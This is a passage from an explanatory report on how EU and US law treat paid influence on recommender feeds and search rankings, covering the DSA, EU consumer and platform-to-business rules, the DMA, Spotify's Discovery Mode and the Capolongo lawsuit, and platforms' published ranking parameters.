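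The option may also have to cover how formal advertisements are chosen, but this is less certain. The DSA defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises "specific information", and it defines an advertisement as a kind of information. Freshfields counts personalised advertisements among the outputs of recommender systems. On that reading, a very large platform would have to give users the option of seeing advertisements chosen without profiling. But the DSA covers ad targeting separately, in Article 26, which suggests that Articles 27 and 38 may have been meant for the rest of the feed.

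### The data protection board's 2026 guidelines

In its final guidelines, adopted on 17 September 2026, the EDPB asks platforms to present the options with and without profiling equally and to avoid nudging users towards profiling. It also asks them to honour users' choices and to stop profiling users while the option without profiling is active.

The 2025 draft called for platforms to present a personalised feed and a feed without profiling equally when someone first uses the service. This might mean two buttons of the same size and colour on one screen, labelled "Personalised feed" and "Feed without profiling". A bright button for the personalised feed and a small grey link to the alternative would be a nudge. Under the draft, a very large platform could use profiling for recommendations only after the user had chosen it, which would rule out a profiled feed by default.

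The draft explains the ban on background profiling in more detail. If Anna turns profiling off on Monday and turns it back on that Friday, the platform may not update its profile of her interests in between to prepare for her return. If she switches several times in one day, it may profile her only while profiling is on. Her Friday feed should therefore not draw on the videos she watched on Wednesday.

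Companies and campaigners disagreed about how far the guidelines should go. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) counted 33 responses, 18 of them from companies or business associations. Some respondents argued that a strict reading of data protection law would hold back innovation in choosing content, while civil society groups wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation. The board added that not all recommender systems pose risks and clarified that the limit on profiling concerns profiling "for the purpose of recommendations".

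That wording matters for commercial data because a platform may still have a lawful reason to use Anna's activity for other purposes, such as detecting fraud, or advertising if she has consented. She may therefore still see advertisements based on her tent purchase in a feed without profiling, unless Article 38 also covers advertisements.

The guidelines are not binding law, and a court could disagree with them, but they show how data protection authorities are likely to read the rules. They cover only the use of personal data, so a platform could follow them fully and still sell higher places in both versions of its feed.

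### Checking what platforms disclose

Users can see whether an advertisement is labelled, but they cannot check a claim that commission plays only a small part in ranking. The DSA gives regulators, auditors and some researchers better access to very large platforms.

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the risks their services create for society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights and consumer protection. They must consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute to these risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. A platform might identify undeclared promotions to teenagers as a risk and respond by prompting creators to declare a promotion when they post a discount code. Because each company does its own assessment, paid ranking will appear in it only if the company considers the risk serious enough.

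Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit of whether the platform has met its duties, including those in Articles 26, 27, 38 and 39. An auditor could compare the terms with the code and find, for example, a commission bonus that the terms leave out. The auditor must give a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the verdict is "positive", the platform has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to explain what it will change or justify not following them. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information, which could include the details of a ranking formula.

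Article 40 lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the platform tested it. The European Commission could ask a shop to rerun a sample of recommendations with the commission bonus set to zero, which would measure directly an effect that outside audits can only estimate. If the first-place product changed in 40% of cases, the shop would struggle to call commission insignificant.

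Researchers can apply for data too, but they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must also concern risks to society or the measures taken to reduce those risks, so checking a single sentence in a platform's terms may not qualify. A study of how paid ranking harms consumers across the EU would be more likely to qualify. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if the data would expose trade secrets, which would probably include commission rates and ranking weights.

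According to DG CNECT's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*, which the Commission published in October 2026, the DSA has so far failed to make it clearer how well large platforms' measures prevent harm from their advertising systems. The DSA requires these platforms to label each advertisement and keep a public archive of them. Neither requirement applies to paid organic ranking unless it counts as an advertisement, so outsiders have even less information about it.

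## When must payment for a higher ranking be disclosed under other EU law?

EU consumer law bans businesses from hiding payment for a higher place in search results. The ban doesn't cover feeds, because it applies only when a consumer has entered a search query. Another EU law requires platforms to explain paid ranking in feeds too, but to sellers rather than users. Feed users have to rely mostly on older, more general rules against misleading consumers, which are harder to enforce.

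### Payment in search results

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005) lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which member states have had to apply since May 2022, added point 11a to this list. Point 11a bans showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or any "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking".

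An authority that finds such a hidden payment does not have to show that it changed what anyone bought. It also does not seem to need proof that the payment changed the product's ranking, so a shop couldn't defend itself by arguing that a rice cooker would have ranked first without the payment.

Under the directive's recitals, payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission per sale or any extra obligation a seller accepts that specifically leads to a higher ranking. A listing fee or membership subscription that covers a broad range of services does not count unless it is meant to secure a higher ranking.

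This is clearer than the DSA's definition of an advertisement, which leaves the status of higher commissions in doubt. If a seller pays 15% commission instead of the usual 5% to join a programme that promises more visibility, the shop must disclose this to people who search for rice cookers. The duty to disclose is less certain if the shop charges all kitchen appliance sellers 15% and its software ranks their products higher because they earn the shop more, since those sellers have not paid specifically for a higher place.

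Two other rules require a general explanation of the ranking. Article 7(4a) of the UCPD applies when people can search among products from different sellers, even if they complete the purchase elsewhere, so it covers price comparison sites. Article 6a of the Consumer Rights Directive covers only marketplaces where people can buy the product, and requires the explanation before the purchase. In both cases, the user must be able to go directly from the results to a section that gives the main ranking parameters and their relative importance. The company does not have to reveal its algorithm or explain each search. Nolteernsting (2025), in *The European Regulatory Framework of Ranking Transparency on Platform Markets*, argues that Article 6a protects consumers no better than Article 7(4a), and that the EU should drop Article 6a.

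A shop that sells higher rankings has to meet both requirements. It could satisfy the second with a page explaining that it ranks mainly by relevance and sales and gives less weight to commission, but point 11a also requires it to disclose the payment itself. The directive doesn't prescribe a label on each product, but it is hard to see how else a shopper would learn which sellers had paid.

Point 11a does not mention payment merely to appear in the results, but the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, tells businesses in its *Rules regarding the ranking of search results* to be clear about "paid inclusion" as well as paid ranking. Search engines are exempt from Article 7(4a) because another law already requires them to publish their main parameters, but they must still follow point 11a.

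### What platforms must tell sellers

The European Parliament and Council (2019) adopted Regulation 2019/1150 to give businesses that depend on platforms fairer and more predictable treatment. Article 5 requires a platform to state its main ranking parameters in its terms for sellers and explain their relative importance. If one of those parameters is sellers' ability to influence their ranking through "direct or indirect remuneration", the platform must also explain how they can do so and what effect it has.

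The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020) interpret remuneration broadly. Direct remuneration is a payment made mainly or only to improve ranking, such as a fee for boosting a business's page on social media. Remuneration is indirect if the seller accepts an obligation that may improve its ranking in practice, such as selling only through the platform, sharing more of its data, or paying a licence fee for a trust mark.

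Suppose the rice cooker's seller starts using the platform's delivery service and the cooker rises in the ranking. If the software gives extra points to every seller who uses the service, the seller's participation is probably indirect remuneration. If the software rewards fast delivery from any company, and the platform's service is faster, it probably isn't. The platform may still have to explain the delivery service's role in the ranking, but not as a form of payment.

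The test in Regulation 2019/1150 is wider than the one for point 11a. An obligation counts under the regulation if a better ranking may be its *practical* effect, whereas the consumer directive's recitals require a higher ranking to be its *specific* effect. A platform could therefore have to tell sellers that using its delivery service improves their ranking, but argue that it need not tell shoppers, because the fee pays for delivery. The rule for sellers is narrower in another respect, because Article 5 applies to payment only if it is a main parameter, while point 11a has no such threshold.

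Platforms don't have to give sellers the exact weight of each parameter, but the European Commission doesn't consider it enough to say only that artificial intelligence determines the ranking. It recommends a simulator as good practice, which might show that raising the commission from 5% to 15% would move the cooker from about 30th place to about 8th. Neither point 11a nor Article 7(4a) entitles shoppers to such a figure.

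Unlike the consumer rules, the regulation covers rankings shown without a search. For the Commission, ranking includes highlighting, editorial choices and the default order of products that people browse. In one of its examples, a marketplace assigns up to 10,000 features to each consumer to personalise its rankings. If a consumer's privacy settings make personalisation less effective, the marketplace may give more weight to payment. People who protect their data would then see more paid ranking, and the marketplace may have to explain this to its sellers.

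### Why a feed falls outside the search rules

The UCPD's definition of ranking is also broad enough to include a feed, because it covers the relative prominence of products, whatever technology produces it. But point 11a, Article 7(4a) and Article 6a apply only to the results of a search query.

A platform's critics might argue that its feed responds to a query. Article 7(4a) covers a query in the form of "a keyword, phrase or other input", and someone who selects "kitchen appliances" and "under €100" has arguably supplied one. It is much harder to treat last week's purchase as a query, because the user was not asking the recommender system for anything, even though the system uses the purchase as input in the technical sense. If every personal detail were a query, every personalised page would be a page of search results, and the word "search" would add nothing to the provision.

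The lawmakers' stated reason for the 2019 rules was that prominent placement in search results has an important impact on consumers, and the same is probably true of prominent placement in a feed. One reason to treat searches differently is that people have clearer expectations of search results than of a feed. But people may also find it harder to notice that something other than relevance has determined the order of a feed, because they have no request to compare it with, as they do when they search.

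### The general rules that remain

Article 7 of the UCPD, which bans misleading omissions, is probably the most useful general rule. A business may not leave out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and under Article 7(2) it must make the commercial intent of a practice clear if the context doesn't. Unlike point 11a, these rules apply only if the omission is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying a different cooker.

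A shopping platform could argue that its commercial intent is obvious because everyone can see that the products are for sale. An authority could reply that the intent behind the *selection* is not obvious, especially under a heading such as "Recommended for you", which suggests that the platform chose the products to suit the user. That heading might also be a misleading claim under Article 6 if payment strongly influenced the selection. A neutral heading such as "More products" would weaken the authority's case.

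Courts applied these general rules to paid ranking before point 11a existed. Nolteernsting describes German decisions that required labels on rankings influenced by commission. In 2017, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that a price comparison site must disclose that it compares only companies that have agreed to pay it commission. The same reasoning could apply to a feed that selects items only from paying sellers.

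Point 11a, which the EU added in 2019, bans hidden payment only in search results. This gives platforms a weak argument that hidden payment in feeds is allowed, because the lawmakers wrote that they were adding the point to "make it clear" that hidden payment in search results was banned. Nolteernsting also regards the 2019 rules as largely clarifying what German law already required. However, the German cases she discusses concern services that people use to look for or compare offers, where they have more reason to expect a neutral ranking than in a feed.

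Two older points on the UCPD's list require neither a search query nor proof that anyone's decision changed, but they cover narrower situations. Point 11 bans using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a business has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make this clear. It was written for advertisements disguised as articles. A creator's paid review looks like a modern equivalent, but a photograph and price in a row of products do not look much like editorial content.

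Point 22 bans businesses from falsely giving the impression that they are not acting as businesses, or from posing as consumers. A cooker manufacturer that posts as a satisfied home cook would break this rule. But point 22 concerns who is behind a message, so it does little to stop a seller that posts under its own name from secretly paying for a higher ranking.

Competitors may also have a claim. Nolteernsting argues that a list of competing products can become comparative advertising when the platform takes payment for better positions, and that the comparison is not objective if the payment is hidden. She discusses search results, but a row of five rival rice cookers in a recommendation feed is also a comparison in a way.

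### One rice cooker in three places

Suppose a shopping platform shows the same €100 rice cooker on a search page, in a "Recommended for you" row and in a video feed. The seller pays the extra 10% commission for more visibility in all three.

On the search page, the platform must disclose the payment and explain the main ranking parameters. Neither duty applies when the user returns to the home page and sees the cooker in the recommended row, although the seller, the payment and the ranking bonus are the same. An authority would have to argue that the platform misled the user by not disclosing the payment.

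In the video feed, the answer also depends on whom the seller paid. If the seller paid a creator to praise the cooker, point 11 probably requires the video to make that clear. If the creator bought the cooker herself and the platform promotes her video because of the seller's commission, point 11 fits less well, because the seller paid for the promotion but nobody paid for the review. It would be false to tell viewers that the creator was paid, but without any disclosure they would not know why they are seeing the video.

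| Rule | Search page | "Recommended for you" row | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD point 11a | Disclose the payment | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| UCPD Article 7(4a) and Consumer Rights Directive Article 6a | Explain the main parameters near the results | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| UCPD Articles 6 and 7 | Apply, but add little | Disclose the payment if hiding it is likely to change decisions | Same as for the row |
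| UCPD points 11 and 22 | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant | Ban hidden paid reviews and sellers posing as consumers |
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5 | Explain payment to sellers if it is a main parameter | Same | Same, if sellers offer products through the feed |

The DSA also requires the platform to give a general explanation in its terms for all three places, and to label the cooker as advertising if it counts as an advertisement.

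If a platform had to mark the cooker as paid on the search page but not in the row, it could gain by selling more paid ranking in the row, where fewer shoppers would notice the payment.

### Rules on the ranking itself

All the rules in the table let a platform sell higher places if it gives the required information. Article 6(5) of the DMA restricts the ranking itself. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and it must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking.

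If a gatekeeper's software adds ranking points to its own phone charger because the gatekeeper owns the brand, the gatekeeper must remove the points, even if it labels the charger "Our brand". A platform that is not a gatekeeper may keep them, at least under Regulation 2019/1150, which only requires it to tell sellers how and why it treats its own products differently. General competition law might still forbid the practice if the platform is dominant.

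The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority explains that whether a ranking involves self-preferencing depends on how a product reached its position, not on the position alone. An investigator would therefore need to examine the ranking process or test what happens to a product's ranking when only the brand's owner changes.

The authority also points out that Article 6(5) bans the conduct without requiring proof of its effects on competition. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission first has to define the market and show that the company is dominant. The case against Google for favouring its own shopping service took about 14 years, from the start of the investigation in 2010 to the final judgment.

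Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper can sell the cooker's seller a boost, but it can't fairly refuse the same boost to a comparable seller or charge that seller twice as much without a good reason. Requiring equal access to boosts protects sellers from discrimination, but it doesn't oblige the gatekeeper to tell shoppers who has bought one.

The article covers feeds because the DMA's definition of ranking includes the prominence of products and services on social networks and video platforms, and does not require a search. Franck and Peitz also discuss how recommender design could be used to circumvent the DMA's other duties. For example, gatekeepers must not stop businesses from charging less on their own websites, but a gatekeeper might achieve much the same result by ranking those businesses lower in its feed.

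### The proposal to repeal the rules for sellers

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing part of Regulation 2019/1150 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It argued that several of the regulation's duties overlap with the DMA and the DSA. According to the Danish authority, neither the European Parliament nor the Council had adopted a formal position on the proposal by June 2026.

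The regulation overlaps with the DSA, and many businesses may not notice if it is lost. In the authority's December 2024 survey, only 16% of Danish businesses knew the regulation well. About 26% of those using online marketplaces found the organic ranking criteria unclear, compared with 19% in 2019, before the regulation applied, although the two samples differed somewhat.

But if the repeal included Article 5, the EU would lose its only general rule that expressly requires companies to explain payment for ranking even when the user hasn't searched for anything. The DSA's rule on main parameters doesn't mention payment and exempts small companies, while the DMA covers only gatekeepers. A small shopping app could then sell places in its feed without having to explain to sellers what they were buying.

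Nolteernsting would instead merge the rules for sellers and consumers. She argues that lawmakers mainly had small businesses in mind, which know little more about ranking technology than an ordinary shopper, whereas the Commission believes that businesses need and understand more detail than consumers do. Her proposed text would require platforms to explain to everyone how direct and indirect payments influence rankings. It would still define a platform by whether people can search on it, and the explanation would have to be easy to reach from the search results. The text would therefore need a further change to show the explanation to people who only scroll.

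## Is a royalty discount for recommendations a hidden advertisement? US law and the Spotify case

The United States has no specific rule on paid ranking in feeds. Its rules on paid material in broadcasting don't cover streaming services, so the main protection is a general ban on deceptive practices. The best-documented test is Spotify's Discovery Mode, in which artists and record labels accept lower royalties on a song in return for a better chance of it being recommended. A listener sued Spotify over the programme in November 2025, but a judge sent her case to private arbitration without deciding whether it deceives anyone.

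### How Discovery Mode works

An artist's team can enrol songs through Spotify's website for artists if the artist has at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs. A song is eligible once it has been out for 30 days and has had at least 20 recent streams in the parts of the app where the programme operates. It must also come from one of 20 named distributors, though other labels and distributors can arrange access with Spotify directly. The team chooses its songs in one month, and the campaign starts on the first day of the next.

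Spotify charges no upfront fee but takes a 30% commission on the recording royalties from every stream of an enrolled song in the affected parts of the app. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these as Radio, Autoplay (which keeps playing music after an album or playlist ends) and the Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre Mixes. Spotify takes no commission on streams anywhere else.

The recommender system uses enrolment as one signal among others when it selects songs. Spotify says that the signal makes a recommendation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and that the system also accounts for listeners who don't engage with a song. Spotify doesn't publish the signal's weight.

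Listeners can find out about the arrangement in three places, none of which identifies the songs involved. Spotify's terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, warn that commercial considerations may influence the selection and placement of anything on the service. A web page that Spotify updated in March 2026 names Discovery Mode and mentions the commission. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025) by Genevieve Capolongo, the listener who sued, quotes a notice in the app that says a promotional tool makes some songs more likely to appear in Radio, Autoplay and certain mixes.

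### When the discount pays for itself

Suppose a song earns $4 per 1,000 streams and gets 10,000 streams a month in the affected parts of the app, which comes to $40. After the 30% commission, it earns $2.80 per 1,000 streams, so it needs 14,286 streams to earn the same $40, or about 43% more (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

The threshold is this high because the commission also applies to the 10,000 streams the song would have had anyway. If the campaign adds only 20%, the song gets 12,000 streams and earns $33.60, so the artist loses $6.40. The campaign may still be worthwhile if new listeners save the song or look up the artist's other work, since 1,600 extra streams elsewhere in the app would make up the loss.

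Artists used to have to guess how many streams a campaign had added. *3 New Spotify Updates That Are Changing Music Marketing* (Houghton, 2026) describes Campaign Lift, a new measure that uses machine learning to estimate how many more streams a song got than it would have had outside the programme. Artists can compare this figure with the 43% threshold, but they can't easily check it because only Spotify has the data on what it recommended and to whom.

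A campaign can also look successful partly because other artists' enrolled songs have pushed down the songs that aren't enrolled. Suppose ten equally popular songs share 100,000 recommended streams, and enrolling a song doubles its weight in the selection.

| Songs enrolled | Streams per enrolled song | Earnings per enrolled song | Streams per other song | Earnings per other song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
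| None | – | – | 10,000 | $40.00 |
| One | 18,182 | $50.91 | 9,091 | $36.36 |
| Nine | 10,526 | $29.47 | 5,263 | $21.05 |
| All ten | 10,000 | $28.00 | – | – |

The first artist to enrol earns about $11 more, and the last earns $28 instead of $21.05. In this example, every artist does better by enrolling, however many others have enrolled. But when all ten enrol, each earns $12 less than when none do, and Spotify keeps the total difference of $120.

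The House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned Spotify of this kind of "race to the bottom" when the company was first testing the programme. What Hi-Fi?'s *Spotify under fire from US Congress over Discovery Mode royalty policy* reports that three other members of Congress later said that if two competing artists both enrol, the effects may cancel out and only Spotify may profit.

In its reply to the committee, Spotify (2021) called Discovery Mode an optional marketing tool and denied that it meant artists were making less money. The example leaves out one way artists could gain together. A band knows which old song it is about to play on tour, and if such knowledge improves recommendations, people may listen more, giving artists more than 100,000 streams to share. But Spotify would have to show that this happens, and it could collect the same information without charging a commission.

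If every song were enrolled, the programme would be less of a problem for listeners, because the songs would return to roughly their original order, as with hotels that all buy the same boost. The order is distorted when only some songs are enrolled, and artists with fewer than 25,000 monthly listeners can't enrol through Spotify's website.

### Broadcasting law and the FTC

The US rules on payola, in sections 317 and 508 of the Communications Act, apply to money, services or anything else of value, which would probably include a royalty discount in return for airplay. But they cover broadcast radio and television, and Spotify is not a broadcaster, as The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* points out. Even the Recording Academy, which compared the programme to payola in *Advocates Resist Spotify Discovery Mode Payola Practices* (2021), accepted that the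 practice was "not explicitly illegal" for streaming services.

The FTC has broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices in most industries, including streaming. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Consumers can't sue under the Act, so they have to rely on other laws, mostly state ones.

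The FTC has explained in several documents how it applies this test to paid content. The most relevant to Discovery Mode is a 2013 letter from FTC staff to search engines, sent after the staff found that the labels they had requested in 2002 had become harder to notice. The staff wrote that people ordinarily expect unpaid results to be ranked by relevance, and that ranking a result even partly based on payment is a form of advertising. If the same reasoning applies to music, an enrolled song is an advertisement whenever the commission helps it get into a mix, and listeners should be able to tell it apart from the other songs.

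Spotify could reply that listeners have less reason to expect a neutral order in a mix than in search results. The letter is also only the staff's interpretation of Section 5, and a court could disagree with it.

The FTC's 2015 guidance on native advertising (advertising that resembles the content around it) applies whether or not the user has searched for something. An advertisement breaks the rules if its format misleads people into thinking it is something else, and any label must be noticeable and close to the item. An enrolled song is presented exactly like the other songs in the mix. The guidance therefore seems to apply, provided that the song's placement counts as an advertisement.

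Capolongo relies more on the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which are mainly used against influencers who hide their sponsors. The Guides define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. A connection between the endorser and the seller needs to be clearly disclosed if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect the endorsement's credibility. On Capolongo's theory, Spotify is the endorser, the label is the seller and the discount is the connection.

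The idea of an endorsement seems to fit Spotify's recommendations less well. A presenter who praises a face serum is making a claim about it, but a song in a mix is the product itself, and Spotify makes no explicit claim about its quality. Capolongo argues that selecting a song implies endorsing it, as a disc jockey's choice of record once did. Her better evidence is Spotify's promise that its AI DJ would talk about artists "we think you'll like", which sounds like an endorsement, but Spotify says that the DJ is not part of Discovery Mode.

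### What Capolongo alleged

Capolongo sued in a federal court in Manhattan on 4 November 2025, on behalf of everyone in the United States who had used Spotify within the time limit for claims. She says she prefers lesser-known artists such as Próxima Parada and Julia Cooper, but Spotify kept recommending Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber to her. She had paid for playlists that Spotify advertised as "made just for you" and "based on your listening habits". She argues that she would have paid less, or nothing, if she had known about the commercial incentives.

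| Claim | What Spotify allegedly did | Money sought |
|---|---|---|
| New York General Business Law, section 349 | Deceived consumers by presenting paid recommendations as neutral | Actual loss or $50, whichever is greater |
| New York General Business Law, section 350 | Advertised its playlists falsely | Actual loss or $500, whichever is greater |
| Fraudulent inducement | Knowingly misled people into subscribing | Compensation and punitive damages |
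| Unjust enrichment | Kept fees that it had gained unfairly | Repayment |

She also asked for triple damages under the two New York laws, and for a court order that would have made Spotify clearly disclose when paid promotion influences a recommendation and stop marketing such playlists as neutral or personalised.

Spotify called the allegations "nonsense", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*. The company said Discovery Mode affects only Radio, Autoplay and certain Mixes, and that Capolongo was wrong to include the Discover Weekly playlist and the AI DJ. It also denied that the programme serves only major labels, saying independent musicians use it widely.

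Spotify's own documents support it on both points. Discover Weekly, Release Radar and the DJ are not on its list of areas affected by Discovery Mode, and the distributors it names include CD Baby and DistroKid, which serve independent musicians. Even the notice that Capolongo quotes limits the programme to Radio, Autoplay and certain mixes. She also accuses Spotify of selling recommendations "to the highest bidder", but Discovery Mode has no bidding, since every artist on Spotify's published terms pays the same 30%.

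Her listening experience is also weak evidence. Drake is one of the most popular musicians in the world, so a recommender system could suggest him to almost anyone without any payment. She doesn't allege that the songs she heard were enrolled, and only Spotify and the rights holders would know whether they were.

Her complaint also covers practices outside Discovery Mode. She cites 2015 press reports of people paying $2,000 to $10,000 for a place on a playlist, and argues that major labels use their bargaining power to get their songs onto Spotify's editorial playlists. Spotify's statement about which areas Discovery Mode covers doesn't address those allegations, but they are much harder to prove because Spotify forbids such payments and publishes no terms for them. Spotify's corrections don't refute the narrower claim about Radio, Autoplay and Mixes, which matters most for recommendation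 feeds.

### Where the claims stand

Spotify did not have to defend the programme in court. When Capolongo opened her account in 2021, she accepted terms that required her to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The terms also barred her from joining or leading a class action. Spotify notified her of new versions of the terms in 2023 and 2025, and she kept using the service.

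On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl enforced the terms, Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports. He dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so Capolongo can't bring them again, and paused the rest of the case until the arbitration ends. Capolongo had objected that the arbitration rules would not let her obtain enough evidence from Spotify, but Koeltl found "no showing" that the procedures would deny her a fair opportunity to present her claims, according to Legal Newsline.

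The loss of the class action matters because each listener's claim is small. Capolongo put hers at roughly $5 to $21, and no lawyer could afford to pursue a claim that size on its own. People said online that every Spotify user could collect $500, a figure that probably comes from section 350. In July, Levine (2026) explained in *Spotify Payola Class Action* that there was no class action, settlement or $500 payout.

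Some lawyers have tried to gather many individual claims instead. The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow advertised for Spotify users in *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), though it has since stopped taking new clients. Spotify's terms make this route slow. The IP Press explains that each side's lawyers first choose 25 cases while the remaining cases wait, then the parties try mediation, and each side chooses 50 more. If 5,000 people filed claims, only 150 would have gone forward after both rounds. Arbitration is also confidential, so the public may never learn whether an arbitrator thought the programme was deceptive.

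Public authorities have a better chance of getting an answer because users' arbitration agreements generally don't bind them. On 22 April 2026, the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music about alleged payola. Benesch, a law firm, notes that authorities may not need to prove that a company intended to deceive consumers or that consumers relied on what it told them. Paxton described such conduct as "prohibited by federal law", according to Complete Music Update's *Music streaming services targeted as Texas Attorney General launches payola investigation*. But the federal payola rules apply to broadcasters, so a case would more likely depend on consumer law. Texas does not appear to have announced any result.

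A lawsuit by the rapper RBX, filed two days before Capolongo's, is sometimes reported alongside it but was about bots that inflate stream counts. Law360 reports that a federal judge in California has permanently dismissed RBX's case, and that decision does not affect the question of paid recommendations.

### Is a discount a payment?

If Spotify paid a label $100 in royalties and the label handed back $30 for promotion, the label would clearly have paid for that promotion. If Spotify instead deducts the $30 before paying the label, both companies end up with the same amounts. *“Dance to my Tune!” Discovery Mode and Built-In Recommendation Bias* (2025) treats the royalty discount as the price that content providers pay for placement, and EU guidance on platforms' dealings with sellers also recognises indirect payment.

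In Discovery Mode, a label accepts a lower royalty specifically in exchange for promotion. The discount applies only to the chosen songs, only during the campaign and only in the parts of the app where Spotify promotes them. If a label instead charged Spotify less for its whole catalogue, and Spotify then recommended that catalogue more, this would look like ordinary buying, since shops routinely favour cheaper suppliers without anyone calling it advertising.

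Spotify weakened the objection in a 2021 letter, where it compared Discovery Mode to the paid marketing campaigns that artists can already run. The comparison helps defend the programme against the charge that it exploits artists, but it also raises the question of why listeners get a label for one kind of paid marketing and not the other.

Calling the discount a payment doesn't make the programme harmful. The law professor Kristelia Garcia called it payola, but "just not the bad kind", in the title of her 2021 Billboard essay.

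### Does "personalised" mean unpaid?

A recommendation can be both personalised and paid for. Suppose Spotify predicts an 85% chance that a listener will enjoy song A and an 80% chance for song B, but B is enrolled and the extra signal puts it first. A would have come first without the commission, but B still suits this listener far better than most songs, and Spotify could truthfully say, as it does on its web page, that it recommends only songs the listener is very likely to enjoy.

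"Based on your listening habits" is therefore true if it means "based partly on" them and false if it means "based only on" them. The legal question is which meaning a reasonable listener would take from it. Capolongo points to a long history of public anger about payola, which suggests that people expect music recommendations to be unpaid. Spotify could reply that everyone knows it is a business and that targeted advertisements are personalised too. Asking listeners would be better evidence than either argument. A fair survey would show one group a playlist with the "Made for" line and another group the same playlist with a neutral title, then ask both whether they thought anyone had paid to influence the choice of songs.

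### Is a general notice enough?

Spotify discloses the programme, and its current web page is clearer than the notices that members of Congress complained about some years ago. According to Complete Music Update, the members described "vague language about commercial considerations" several clicks deep in the app.

Someone who reads the page will know that payment influences some of the songs in a Daily Mix, but not which ones. Few people will read it before subscribing, and "made just for you" is far more prominent. The FTC has long held that a disclosure in small print doesn't correct a misleading headline. If the marketing implies that recommendations are unpaid, the notice probably appears too late and too far from the songs to correct that impression.

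Spotify could put a notice on each song, because it has to identify every affected stream to charge the commission. Wording the notice is difficult because many of the plays would have happened without the discount. "The artist or record label pays Spotify a commission when it plays this song here" would be true every time, but it would be easy to miss, since people often listen to Radio and Autoplay with the phone in a pocket. A spoken announcement, which broadcasting law requires, would be harder to miss, but few listeners would want one before every enrolled song.

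### What harm must a listener show?

The FTC only has to show that a deception is likely to affect consumers' choices. A listener who sues for damages generally has to show a loss, and New York's courts don't accept the deception itself as the loss. Capolongo argues that Spotify could charge more because people believed its recommendations were neutral. At $11.99 a month, her subscription would have cost about $310 between September 2023 and the lawsuit, so her estimate of $5 to $21 is 2% to 7% of the price.

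To support a figure like that, an economist could ask people how much they would pay for the same service with and without a clear notice about Discovery Mode. The difference might well be close to zero, because subscribers also pay for unlimited music without advertisements, and most of what they play may have nothing to do with the programme. Capolongo has kept her own subscription, which Spotify could use as evidence that the information doesn't matter much to her. She replies that if she left, she would lose the playlists she has built over the years.

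Listeners on the free version have an even harder case because they paid no subscription fee that could have been too high. Capolongo included them in her proposed class, and she also claims that Spotify misused listeners' data and denied them information they were entitled to. These claims describe the problem with hidden paid ranking better than an overcharge of a few dollars does, but the harms they allege are much harder to value in money. An order requiring disclosure would therefore suit the complaint better than damages, and a regulator is better placed than a single listener to obtain one.

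## Have platforms complied, and what have regulators and courts done?

The largest platforms now publish explanations of how their recommender systems work, and most give creators a tool for labelling paid posts. Auditors have approved most of these measures, but their tests differed so much that the results are hard to compare. The European Commission has fined X, partly over its advertisement archive, and Dutch judges have ordered Meta to respect users' choice of a feed without profiling. Neither case settled whether a platform must tell users when payment affects its organic ranking.

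### What Instagram, TikTok and YouTube publish

Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, compared how three platforms stated their main parameters under Article 27 of the DSA. Fabbri used the platforms' first official audits, from 2024, and checked the platforms' explanations against the apps. In the table, a "signal" is a piece of data the system uses, such as whether someone watched a video to the end.

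| Platform | Main parameters | Signals | Control options | Auditor's verdict on Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | The top predictions about a user and the top signals behind them | 442, across ten recommender systems | 55 | EY: positive |
| TikTok | User interactions, content information and user information | 170 | 22 | KPMG: negative on users' options, positive on the explanation of criteria |
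| YouTube | Twelve areas, including watch history, likes and survey responses | More than 80 billion | One for each area | EY: positive |

YouTube's 80 billion presumably counts individual pieces of data rather than kinds of data, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures.

None of the parameters Fabbri describes involves payments, commissions or data from outside businesses. This is clearer for TikTok and YouTube, whose broad categories he lists, than for Instagram, where he gives only examples of the 442 signals. The closest is YouTube's "Google Activity", which can include what people do on Google's other services.

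The omission doesn't prove a breach, since a platform has no payment to declare if payment doesn't affect its organic ranking. Meta didn't start using other businesses' data to choose organic posts until July 2026, and then only outside Europe. But TikTok's "heated" videos would have bypassed all three of its categories, because staff chose them by hand. Booking.com tells guests that commission can affect its default order, so a platform can evidently mention payment without revealing its ranking formula.

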